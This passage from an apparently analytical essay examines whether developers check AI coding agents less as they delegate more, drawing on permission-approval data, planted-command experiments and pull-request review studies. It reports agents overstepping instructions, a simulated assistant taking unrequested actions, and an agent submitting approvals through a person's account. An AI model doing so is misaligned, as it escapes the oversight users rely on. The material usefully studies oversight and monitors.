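Here, spending four more minutes on writing reduces the chance of a wrong guess by 40 percentage points, which saves time overall if a wrong guess wastes more than 10 minutes. For changes she will keep, the careful instruction lets her finish about 3.6 tasks an hour instead of 3.2. Rushing the instruction would slow her down, however many agents she has.

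She may rush anyway. The hasty instruction gets the agent working four minutes sooner, but she loses time later, during review. Someone who dislikes seeing an agent idle will feel the four-minute delay immediately and may not connect the later correction with the sentence she left out. Idle capacity could plausibly make instructions vaguer in this way, though nobody has tested it.

The example also assumes that she notices every wrong guess. If she misses some, a careful specification becomes more valuable, because fewer guesses go wrong and she has something to check the result against. A reusable file can save more time. If spending 30 minutes writing one made a 1-minute instruction as good as a 5-minute one, by the eighth task it would have saved more time than it took to write.

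For exploratory work, a vague instruction is often the better choice. The developer may not know enough to write a good specification, and she can easily throw away a bad result. Willison recommends a method from another programmer, Josh Bleecher Snyder, who calls it sending out a scout. You give an agent a difficult task with no intention of keeping its code, and see which files it changes and where it gets stuck. You then use what you learned to write a proper specification for the real attempt. The method becomes riskier if the scout's code works well enough that a busy person decides to keep it, because nobody decided what that code was supposed to do.

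## Do people check agents less while they are working?

While an agent is working, its user can check on it mainly by answering its requests for permission and by watching it and interrupting if something looks wrong. Experienced users let agents do more without asking, and experiments suggest that people often approve requests they should refuse. But experienced users also interrupt more, so it is harder to tell whether people supervise running agents less overall.

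### Why more agents mean more requests

Anthropic found that each prompt to Claude Code led to about 10 actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than 100. Under the original default settings, Claude Code could read and search files freely but had to ask permission before changing files or running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that these requests made it impossible to start a large task and walk away.

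OpenAI's Codex asks for approval less often. By default, it can edit files in a chosen folder and run commands that affect only that folder, but it needs permission for anything more, such as using the internet. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval. At that rate, an agent that takes five actions a minute would make about 22 requests an hour, and five such agents would make 108, or one every 33 seconds.

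Each agent also stops until someone answers its approval request, so a person who dislikes idle agents has a reason to approve quickly. Users can also keep agents busy by turning off the requests entirely or writing rules that approve certain commands in advance. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any code. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open at once, lets software decide which actions to block, and checks in when he needs to.

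### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported on millions of interactions with the company's models, some in Claude Code and some through other companies' software. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions. They timed each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify how complex each task was and why people interrupted, instead of reading the sessions themselves.

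| Measure | Earlier or less experienced | Later or more experienced | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% | Over 40% | Users with under 50 sessions and users with 750 |
| Turns the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% | Users with about 10 sessions and much more experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes | Autumn 2025 and January 2026 |
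| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff | 5.4 | 3.3 | August and December 2025 |

Only one turn in a thousand lasts longer than the times in the table. The median turn took about 45 seconds throughout. Anthropic points out that the longest turns grew steadily rather than jumping when a new model came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may have learned to trust the agent with more, or given it more ambitious tasks. The longest turns then shortened somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

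The staff figures fit the idea that people check less because agents have improved. Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled as interventions fell by about 40%. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the intervention figure is an average over all sessions, including easy ones. The figures also can't show whether staff overlooked more of the remaining mistakes.

Agents can also get a person involved again by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In the public logs that Baumann and colleagues studied, however, users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, more often than Claude Code asked for clarification. Those logs are a much smaller sample and may not be typical, but it would still be risky to stop watching an agent on the assumption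 that it will ask when it is unsure.

### What interruptions reveal about attention

Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise. Newcomers approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

A less reassuring explanation is that approving has become a habit, and people turn off requests they had already stopped reading. The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because some of the rise would happen even if people paid no more attention than before. With auto-approve on, people have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action that they could otherwise have refused.

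Greater use of auto-approve probably explains only part of why experienced users interrupt more often, in 9% of turns rather than 5%. A rough calculation assumes that people's interruption rates with auto-approve on and off stay fixed, and that both kinds of session have similar numbers of turns. For the increase in auto-approve from 20% to 40% of sessions to explain the whole rise, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns with it on and 1% with it off. A gap that large seems unlikely. Experienced users may also notice more problems or give the agent harder tasks.

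People can also interrupt an agent without monitoring it carefully. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, which usually means the person had followed what the agent was doing. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and people can notice a slow agent without reading anything. In another 14%, the person had enough help to carry on alone or wanted to take the next step themselves.

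The 91% of turns without an interruption are even harder to interpret, because the person may have read everything and found nothing wrong, or may not have been watching. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked.

Careful checking can also leave little trace in usage logs. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a hidden mistake. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing on tasks where they found and fixed the mistake, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. Typing speed and the amount of cursor movement made no difference. The participants were mostly checking code the agent had already written, but logs of people watching an agent work have the same problem, since someone who is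 thinking can look the same as someone who has left.

In the public logs, people who delegate more don't seem to compensate by interrupting the agent more. Baumann and colleagues found similar interruption rates, between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, whether the agent wrote all, some or none of the code that developers kept. The rate also stayed stable over time. Users objected after a turn ended roughly ten times as often as they interrupted one, so most correction happens once the agent has stopped.

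### Who is left after 750 sessions

Another weakness of Anthropic's comparison between new and experienced users is that many new users never become experienced. The comparison included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may already have differed from other users when they signed up.

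Suppose 100 people try Claude Code, and 20 of them always use auto-approve while the other 80 never do. If all 20 keep using Claude Code but only 30 of the other 80 do, the share using auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. The people who leave might well be those who hate answering approval requests but don't trust auto-approve.

Developers seem to differ a lot in how much freedom they give agents. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between people explained 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between kinds of work, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%. This makes it plausible that part of Anthropic's trend comes from which users stay.

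Some people do change, though. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners about permission requests, and 34% of the 107 who answered said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing the same kinds of request. Researchers need to follow the same people to separate changes in behaviour from changes in who remains. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) did this for 400 reviewers of finished agent code, who approved more of it as they gained experience.

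### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. It warns of approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the acceptance rate was 97% by August 2026.

Even careful people would have approval rates this high if nearly every request was harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are dangerous. Someone who catches nine of the ten approves 99.1% of requests, and someone who catches only one approves 99.9%. The second person lets through nine times as many dangerous actions, but their approval rate is only 0.8 percentage points higher.

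Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated reviewer approved about 99% of the requests it received inside the company, yet blocked 90% of the actions in a test set where the agent overstepped its instructions. Claude Code's users refuse a larger share of requests than the reviewer did inside OpenAI, though the two products require approval for different things. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because better agents should make fewer requests that deserve a refusal.

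In a more telling comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't click "yes" to everything. However, even attentive people would reject more plans than commands, because a plan often helps people work out what they want, while most commands are routine steps towards something they have already agreed to.

Some requests also give people too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports, and in 31 of them the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything, so reading the request carefully wouldn't help much unless the person also opened the script. Auto-approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports, including some of those 31. People turn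 it on because they might otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. We can't tell from this count how risky auto-approval is, since we don't know how many sessions used it without trouble.

By mid-2026 many people had turned off some or all of their agents' permission requests. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either done this or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands. Approval rates leave out the actions these people allowed in advance. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviewed five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to approving actions by hand was often an AI reviewer that users could barely control.

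### Planting a dangerous request

Researchers can test whether people are paying attention by planting a request that anyone reading it should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary request, though approving it did nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

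Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. This is the most direct evidence that repeated requests make people less attentive.

But fatigue can't be the main reason for the poor results, because testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They were working in a test environment with no project of their own to protect, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. Some may not have understood the command. It is also unclear whether Anthropic chose at random when the dangerous request would appear. If it didn't, the testers who had seen 50 requests may have been those who clicked through them fastest. Anthropic used the results to support making its automated check the default for new sessions on most paid plans from 14 August.

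People did better in an experiment that described each action in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 US residents from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant as it handled a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action clearly distinguished necessary actions from unrequested ones, allowing 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unrequested ones.

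Of these participants, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of the approvals were probably deliberate, since many people would be happy for an assistant to confirm their flight without being asked.

Yan found no sign that people judge requests better when they get fewer of them, as they should if fatigue were the main problem. When software handled the safer actions and passed on only 10 requests, participants still approved 46% of the unrequested actions. A third group set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask each time, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions it asked about. The comparison with this group is less exact because their rules determined which requests they saw. The session also took only about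 11 minutes, and even 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

### Trust, deadlines and several agents

People are selective about which requests they read, which is a roughly sensible way to use limited attention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). But 77% looked more closely when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 32% paid less attention once an agent had proved reliable.

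Deadlines can lead people to check less, even though they don't make an agent any safer. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something. Another described having three hours to finish a job, reading nothing, and shipping the result once it seemed to work. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as proof that someone wants the agent to have permission in future.

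The survey by Wu and colleagues also gives reason to doubt that people who delegate more compensate by being careful elsewhere. Of all the developers surveyed, 64% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access.

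About a fifth of respondents often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files without looking closely. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. But 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which could catch some of what they approved without close review.

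None of these studies compared how the same person answers requests with one agent running and with five. Anthropic and OpenAI could check their own usage data to see whether people approve the same kinds of request faster when other agents are waiting. Faster approval could just mean that people had become more efficient, so the companies would also need to plant dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, and test whether people with more agents waiting catch fewer of them.

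## Do people review finished work less?

A finished pull request leaves a better record than an agent session does, because the project's history usually shows which accounts approved the change, when they approved it and what they wrote. At the company that researchers have followed most closely, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as output rose, and commented on a smaller share too. In public projects, ordinary contributors' changes get a human review about as often as before, but reviewers write about half as many comments per line of code.

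### A company that wanted twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its several hundred engineers a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month, and it did not limit engineers' spending on AI tools. He et al. obtained the company's records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The records start before most of these developers used AI.

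The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost none to about 90%.

To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it. They couldn't simply compare users with non-users, because early users were already far more productive before they started. To account for anything that raised everyone's output, they subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 28 after she starts using AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. She would presumably have reached 22 anyway, so the method attributes the increase from 22 to 28,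 or about 27%, to AI. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, because it compares two changes and people start at different times.

The method works only if the output of developers who started using AI would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues' output. Their output was flat in the months before they started, which supports this assumption. The estimates would still be wrong if people tended to start using AI in the same month they decided to work harder. The average increase after adoption was between about 14% and 42%, depending on the statistical method. The increase grew with use, and the researchers' preferred estimate is that by April 2026 developers were producing about 1.5 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI.

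Reviewers had more pull requests to read, and the median one grew from 35 changed lines to 61. This growth suggests that developers did not meet the target just by cutting the same work into smaller pieces.

### What happened to review at that company

The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were contributing. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

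The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share approved without a comment stayed at roughly half.

Output grew so much that the total amount of reviewing increased, which these percentages don't show. The table applies the percentages to 100 pull requests before the change and the corresponding 310 after it.

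| Human review received | Before | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

People at this company did more reviewing than before but covered a smaller share of the code. They commented on about two thirds more pull requests, while the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

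The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for close reading and approved the other changes without it. Better code could also explain why a smaller share of changes drew comments, but the improvement would have had to offset the extra volume almost exactly, which would be quite a coincidence.

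A silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the code, and half of all pull requests got one even before output rose sharply. Automated reviewers may also have raised the small points that people used to comment on. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers at a large multinational company, found that AI clears up low-level issues but also found shallower review. Developers who had adopted AI review were no less likely to struggle with the volume.

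Automated comments can't replace everything human reviewers write. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* that over 95% of comments by AI reviewers point out defects or suggest improvements to the code. Human reviewers also ask questions to understand a change, discuss how to test it and pass on what they know. A team that relies on automated review may find the same bugs but end up with fewer people who understand the code.

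The records also show the kind of queue that forms when reviewers are near capacity. Before output rose sharply, the slowest 10% of pull requests with a commented review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked at around 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Delays across the whole company fell, but largely because a smaller share of changes went through this queue.

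Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall in human review came from a management decision rather than from tired or careless reviewers. Some firms have gone further. *Level Up!* quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

### Was the target responsible?

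It is tempting to blame the target. It counted merged pull requests and ignored review, and within months of the announcement automated review was more common than human review. But the announcement itself seems to have done little to output. He and colleagues associate it with a rise of about 10%, which disappears once they account for how much each developer had used AI. Developers who never took up AI had the same target, so if people had simply responded to it by rushing, everyone's output should have jumped in the summer of 2025. (The target did set off a wave of AI adoption, so its full effect could be much larger than 10%.)

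The target's effect on review is even harder to isolate. The researchers could compare developers' output because developers started using AI at different times. That comparison doesn't work for review, because even developers who never use AI have to review colleagues' AI-written changes, so nobody at the company was unaffected. The researchers therefore describe the company-wide review figures without estimating what caused them. Claude Code also arrived around the time of the announcement, and three new models followed between September and February. Separating the target's effect from the effects of these tools would require a similar company that had the same tools but no target.

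*Level Up!* overstates the mandate's effect when it describes it as "pushing AI review to largely replace human review". People were still reviewing about two thirds of pull requests at the end, and He and colleagues can't show that the target caused the shift toward AI review.

When the researchers compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were no less likely than others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. If reviewers were checking less because they had come to trust agents, they should have skipped the agents' changes first. Human review fell for both kinds of change, which fits better with overloaded reviewers or new company rules.

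This evidence has gaps too. By the end, only about one in ten pull requests lacked the AI label, and some of those probably contained AI-written code. People may also have come to trust the automated reviewers, which examined nearly everything. That trust might have been justified, since the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise.

The study also followed reviewers around the month they started using AI themselves. Their silent approvals then rose faster than their commented reviews. This is the closest the study comes to showing that people who delegate more check less carefully, but they started using AI just as everyone's workload was growing, which could also explain the change.

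### How often people review changes in public projects

Thousands of software projects publish their full history on GitHub, so researchers can check whether the same thing is happening elsewhere. The researchers' main results seem to contradict each other.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had been reviewed only by AI. A person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

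However, in projects where both agents and people opened pull requests, 29% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of people's, and a person took part in reviewing about 30% of each. In the remaining projects, about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Some of these projects may have had only one active developer, and so nobody else to review the work. The 61% figure therefore largely reflects which projects the agents were working in.

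Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that people were reviewing a growing share of agents' changes. They collected the histories of 2,860 projects that had pull requests from both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had received no human review. By February 2026, the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the figure of about 14% for changes written by people.

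In projects that merged some changes unreviewed, people left 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactorings (which reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Skipping review of the changes that seem least risky can be sensible, but tests may be a poor choice, because a faulty test that nobody has read can leave bugs in the program undetected.

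The third study, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), has the most recent data. It covers 2,135 public code repositories belonging to organisations that develop AI. The paper mainly proposes audits of whether developers understand their own systems, and it uses review as a rough measure of attention. Around 80% of merged changes with no trace of AI were reviewed by someone other than their author, much the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI.

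That gap disappears if projects are weighted by their number of core contributors instead of their number of merged changes. With that weighting, the rates in June 2026 were 78.2% without traces of AI and 78.1% with them.

The big exception is accounts that submit in bulk. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but only about 20% in June 2026. The researchers picked the accounts by volume alone and didn't check whether they used AI, though few people could write that many changes by hand. In repositories that were active throughout the study, people reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, so most of the drop comes from bulk accounts working in other, often newer, repositories.

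Bulk accounts' share of merged changes rose from 5% to 15%. Across all changes in the study, people reviewed about 76% in early 2024 and 68% in June 2026. The review rate for ordinary contributors' changes without traces of AI held steady over that time. The overall rate fell mainly because more of the code came from sources that people seldom review.

### Why the figures disagree

The studies differ in which changes they include and in what they accept as a review.

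| Study | Changes included | What counts as a review | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | All at one company | A review by a person, with or without a comment | 89%, falling to 68% |
| Duma and colleagues | Agents' changes in popular projects | A written comment by a person or an AI | 39% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents' merged changes in projects that people also contribute to | Any human review, even if only by the person who ran the agent | Under 50%, rising to about 88% |
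| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged changes in AI projects, excluding bulk accounts | A formal review by a person other than the author | In June 2026, 71% with traces of AI and 79% without |

**Silent approvals.** Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they couldn't tell whether anyone had read it. By that rule, the share of changes without a human review at the company He and colleagues studied would have risen from 61% to 79% over the study period, instead of from 11% to 32%. The choice of rule changes the share by about 50 percentage points, while the rise over the period is about 20 points under either rule.

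Records can also overstate human review. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports that at a financial technology start-up, 71 of 263 merges had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through a person's account.

In Agarwal and colleagues' data, whether agents' changes get less independent review than people's depends on how you count the developer who started the agent. That developer was the only human involved in 40% of the average project's agent-written changes. If the agent counts as the author, the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and about 66% of agents' changes had one, compared with 48% of changes written by people. If the agent counts as a tool, the developer is checking her own work, and the figure for agents' changes drops to 25%.

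The stricter reading is usually better for judging oversight. The person who wrote a vague instruction is poorly placed to notice what it left out, and if she is running several agents, she has reason to hurry. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) also suggests that agents' changes get less independent scrutiny. It found that the same account submitted and merged the change in 78% of agents' merged pull requests, compared with 58% of people's.

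The measured review rate depends on how projects are weighted. Suppose one project has 90 contributors and reviews 90 of its 100 AI-written changes, while another has 10 contributors and reviews 450 of its 900. The review rate is 54% if every change counts equally, but 86% if each project is weighted by its number of contributors. The first figure is a better measure of how much code goes unchecked, while the second better reflects how developers typically work, so it is more relevant to whether people in general have become careless. Bodkin and colleagues' results suggest that most developers haven't, and that a few very productive sources account for much of the unreviewed code.

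Duma and colleagues used pull requests from 2025, and their results agree fairly well with those of Agarwal and colleagues, who found that most of the agents' changes went unreviewed in that period. Agarwal and colleagues then followed the projects into 2026 and found that review became more common. In May 2025, 34% of the projects using agents merged every one of the agents' changes unreviewed, and by February 2026 only 13% did. Teams may have become more careful after some bad experiences, or agents may have spread from enthusiasts to teams that already reviewed everything. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right.

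### How closely people look

A project can review every change and still do it badly. Researchers can't see how hard a reviewer thought about a change, so they mostly count review comments.

Bodkin and colleagues found that reviewers wrote about 4.0 comments per thousand changed lines in early 2024. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 1.8 for changes without traces of AI and 1.4 for changes with them. The count covers only changes that a person reviewed, so unreviewed changes don't contribute to the fall.

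Most of the decline comes from larger changes. Based on the published totals, the average reviewed change without traces of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments on it fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. Changes with traces of AI averaged about 770 lines and also drew about 1.1 comments. Reviewers apparently write about the same amount on each pull request, however long it is. They don't necessarily miss more, because some of the extra lines are in program-generated files that nobody would normally read. But if the added code is as likely to contain mistakes as the rest, each mistake is now less likely to get a comment.

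Agents' changes also go through review faster. In the projects Agarwal and colleagues studied, half of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. The median agent-written change took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026, while the median for human-written changes rose from about five hours to eight. Twenty minutes is long enough to read a small change properly, but the increase suggests that fewer people were merging agents' work without reading it.

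For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers read 364 merged pull requests by agents. In 79% of them, nobody had visibly asked for a revision or edited the code. People did one or the other in 59% of the pull requests by GitHub's Copilot, 23% of those by Devin and under 1% of those by OpenAI's Codex. Codex users are unlikely to care so much less about their code. They may tend to finish correcting the agent in a private session and open a pull request only when they are satisfied, in which case the public record misses most of their review.

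Zhong and colleagues, however, found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. That could mean that people examine AI code more carefully, or that it needs more fixing.

Comment counts reflect problems as well as attention, and they seem to mean something different when an agent wrote the code. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, each extra reviewer comment went with 2.7% higher odds that a person's pull request would be merged, but 2.8% lower odds for an agent's. A long discussion of an agent's change often means the change has problems. Duma and colleagues also found that, in projects with pull requests from both people and agents, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as a request to fix a failed check, rather than assessments of the code. The share was under 2%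 on people's pull requests.

If agents improve, reviewers should leave fewer comments even if they read just as carefully as before. A fall in comments is good evidence of less careful review only if the number of faults in the code has stayed the same, and none of these studies measured whether it had.

### The same reviewers over time

*Habituation at the Gate* avoids some of these problems by following the same 400 reviewers over time. Each had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, and together they wrote 11,429 reviews in 2025. The paper split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

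The paper argues that reviewers were approving out of habit. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell during the first half of the year, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents' changes weren't getting smaller either. The paper also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. If better agents were the explanation, approval should have risen over the year for both newcomers and veterans.

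The paper's weak point is that it treats a fall in comments as evidence of habit, on the grounds that people with good reason to trust agents would approve more often but inspect just as closely. A reviewer who inspects better code just as closely will still find less to comment on. The paper also found that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. Either explanation would produce this pattern, since people usually write more when they ask for changes than when they approve. The effects of experience and date are also hard to separate, because both increase with every review a person does, and half of these people had done no more than 17. Their teams may also have learned to give agents better instructions.

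Review delays suggest pressure more strongly. The median time between someone opening a pull request and the reviewer responding rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Reviewers who had simply learned to trust agents could have responded faster. We would expect people with a growing backlog to respond later and write shorter comments, though reviewers may also have left agents' changes until last because those changes seemed less urgent.

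These results don't really conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that coverage improved, because more of the agents' changes can get a review even as each reviewer writes less about them.

Reviewers with too much to read can also turn work away. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents said they were more willing to put effort into an AI-written change if it had a limited scope, a clear rationale, evidence beyond passing the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. When these were missing, they were more likely to postpone the change, examine it more strictly or reject it. People may describe themselves as stricter than they are on a busy day. And while a maintainer of a public project can refuse a stranger's pull request fairly easily, an engineer whose colleagues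 all have a target to meet will find it much harder to send their work back unread.

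## Does less human checking let more errors through?

The best evidence that less checking need not let more errors through comes from the company whose engineers doubled their output. People there reviewed a smaller share of changes, but the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. In experiments, however, people often miss faults in an agent's work while feeling sure they have checked it.

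### Reverts and later fixes

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it broke something. He and colleagues found that reverts fell slightly as a share of the company's pull requests. AI use at its April 2026 level was associated with 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer, but only 1.4 times as many reverts. If thinner review had let through many more bad changes, the share should have risen.

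Developers can also leave a faulty change in place and repair it, so the researchers looked for later bug fixes. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after their other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which faulty code would not explain. The gap between the two figures is small and could easily be chance, so the developers were apparently just busier.

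Less reassuringly, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole. Developers may have been clearing out old bugs, which agents make easy to fix, or repairing new ones, and the researchers had no bug-tracker records to distinguish the two. They also identified bug fixes mainly by their titles. AI tools write more consistent titles than people do, so part of the growth may only reflect better labelling.

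Reverts are also an insensitive measure of review. Suppose developers revert 2% of the changes that a person reviewed and 4% of unreviewed changes. When the unreviewed share rises from 11% to 32%, as it did at this company, the overall revert rate rises only from 2.2% to 2.6%. Better agents or automated reviewers could offset that rise by preventing a sixth of all reverts. Unreviewed changes could therefore be twice as risky without the company's totals showing it.

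Some faults also take longer to appear. The share of AI-written changes rose fastest after November 2025, which means much of that code was less than six months old when the records ended in April 2026. A fault that matters only at the end of the tax year, or once the number of customers has doubled, may not have had time to appear. A security flaw can go unnoticed in working code for years, because nothing goes wrong until an attacker finds it.

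Developers also don't usually revert a change for being hard to read. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that most changes made in response to review improve the code's structure or documentation, and only a minority correct what the program does. If so, the main harm from less review would be code that works but is harder to understand and change, which would not show up in a count of reverts.

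Research on the downsides of AI-assisted coding is mixed. He and colleagues cite one study that found that public projects adopting the coding tool Cursor sped up in the short term but ended up with more complex code. Another study they cite found that AI assistance weakened developers' understanding of their code and their sense of owning it. But in a controlled experiment, developers who took over code written with AI help had no more trouble extending it than those who took over code written without it.

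### What automated reviewers catch

The revert rate may have held steady because automated reviewers found what people would otherwise have caught. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards.

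The second figure is impressive because those bugs had got past whatever review the project did. If people catch 50 of 100 bugs before merging and discover the other 50 later, then at these rates an AI reviewer working alone would catch about 72, and people and AI together about 82. Replacing human review with AI review could therefore reduce the number of missed bugs, though keeping both would reduce it further.

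This calculation covers only bugs that somebody eventually noticed. The AI reviewers also did worse on large changes and on bugs they could find only by connecting distant parts of a program. Some accepted a misleading description of what a change did.

AI reviewers have particular trouble with rules that nobody has told them. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed short functions with one planted bug each. It found all five textbook mistakes, such as mishandled leap years, in every run. For bugs that took knowledge of the particular business or field to spot, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. The tests were tiny, but the difference is easy to explain. In the earlier online shop example, an AI reviewer can't know that the download must include every order unless that is written in the code or the instructions.

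### Whether people catch planted faults

People are supposed to supply that kind of knowledge. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with hidden mistakes tested whether they do. Each participant did six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

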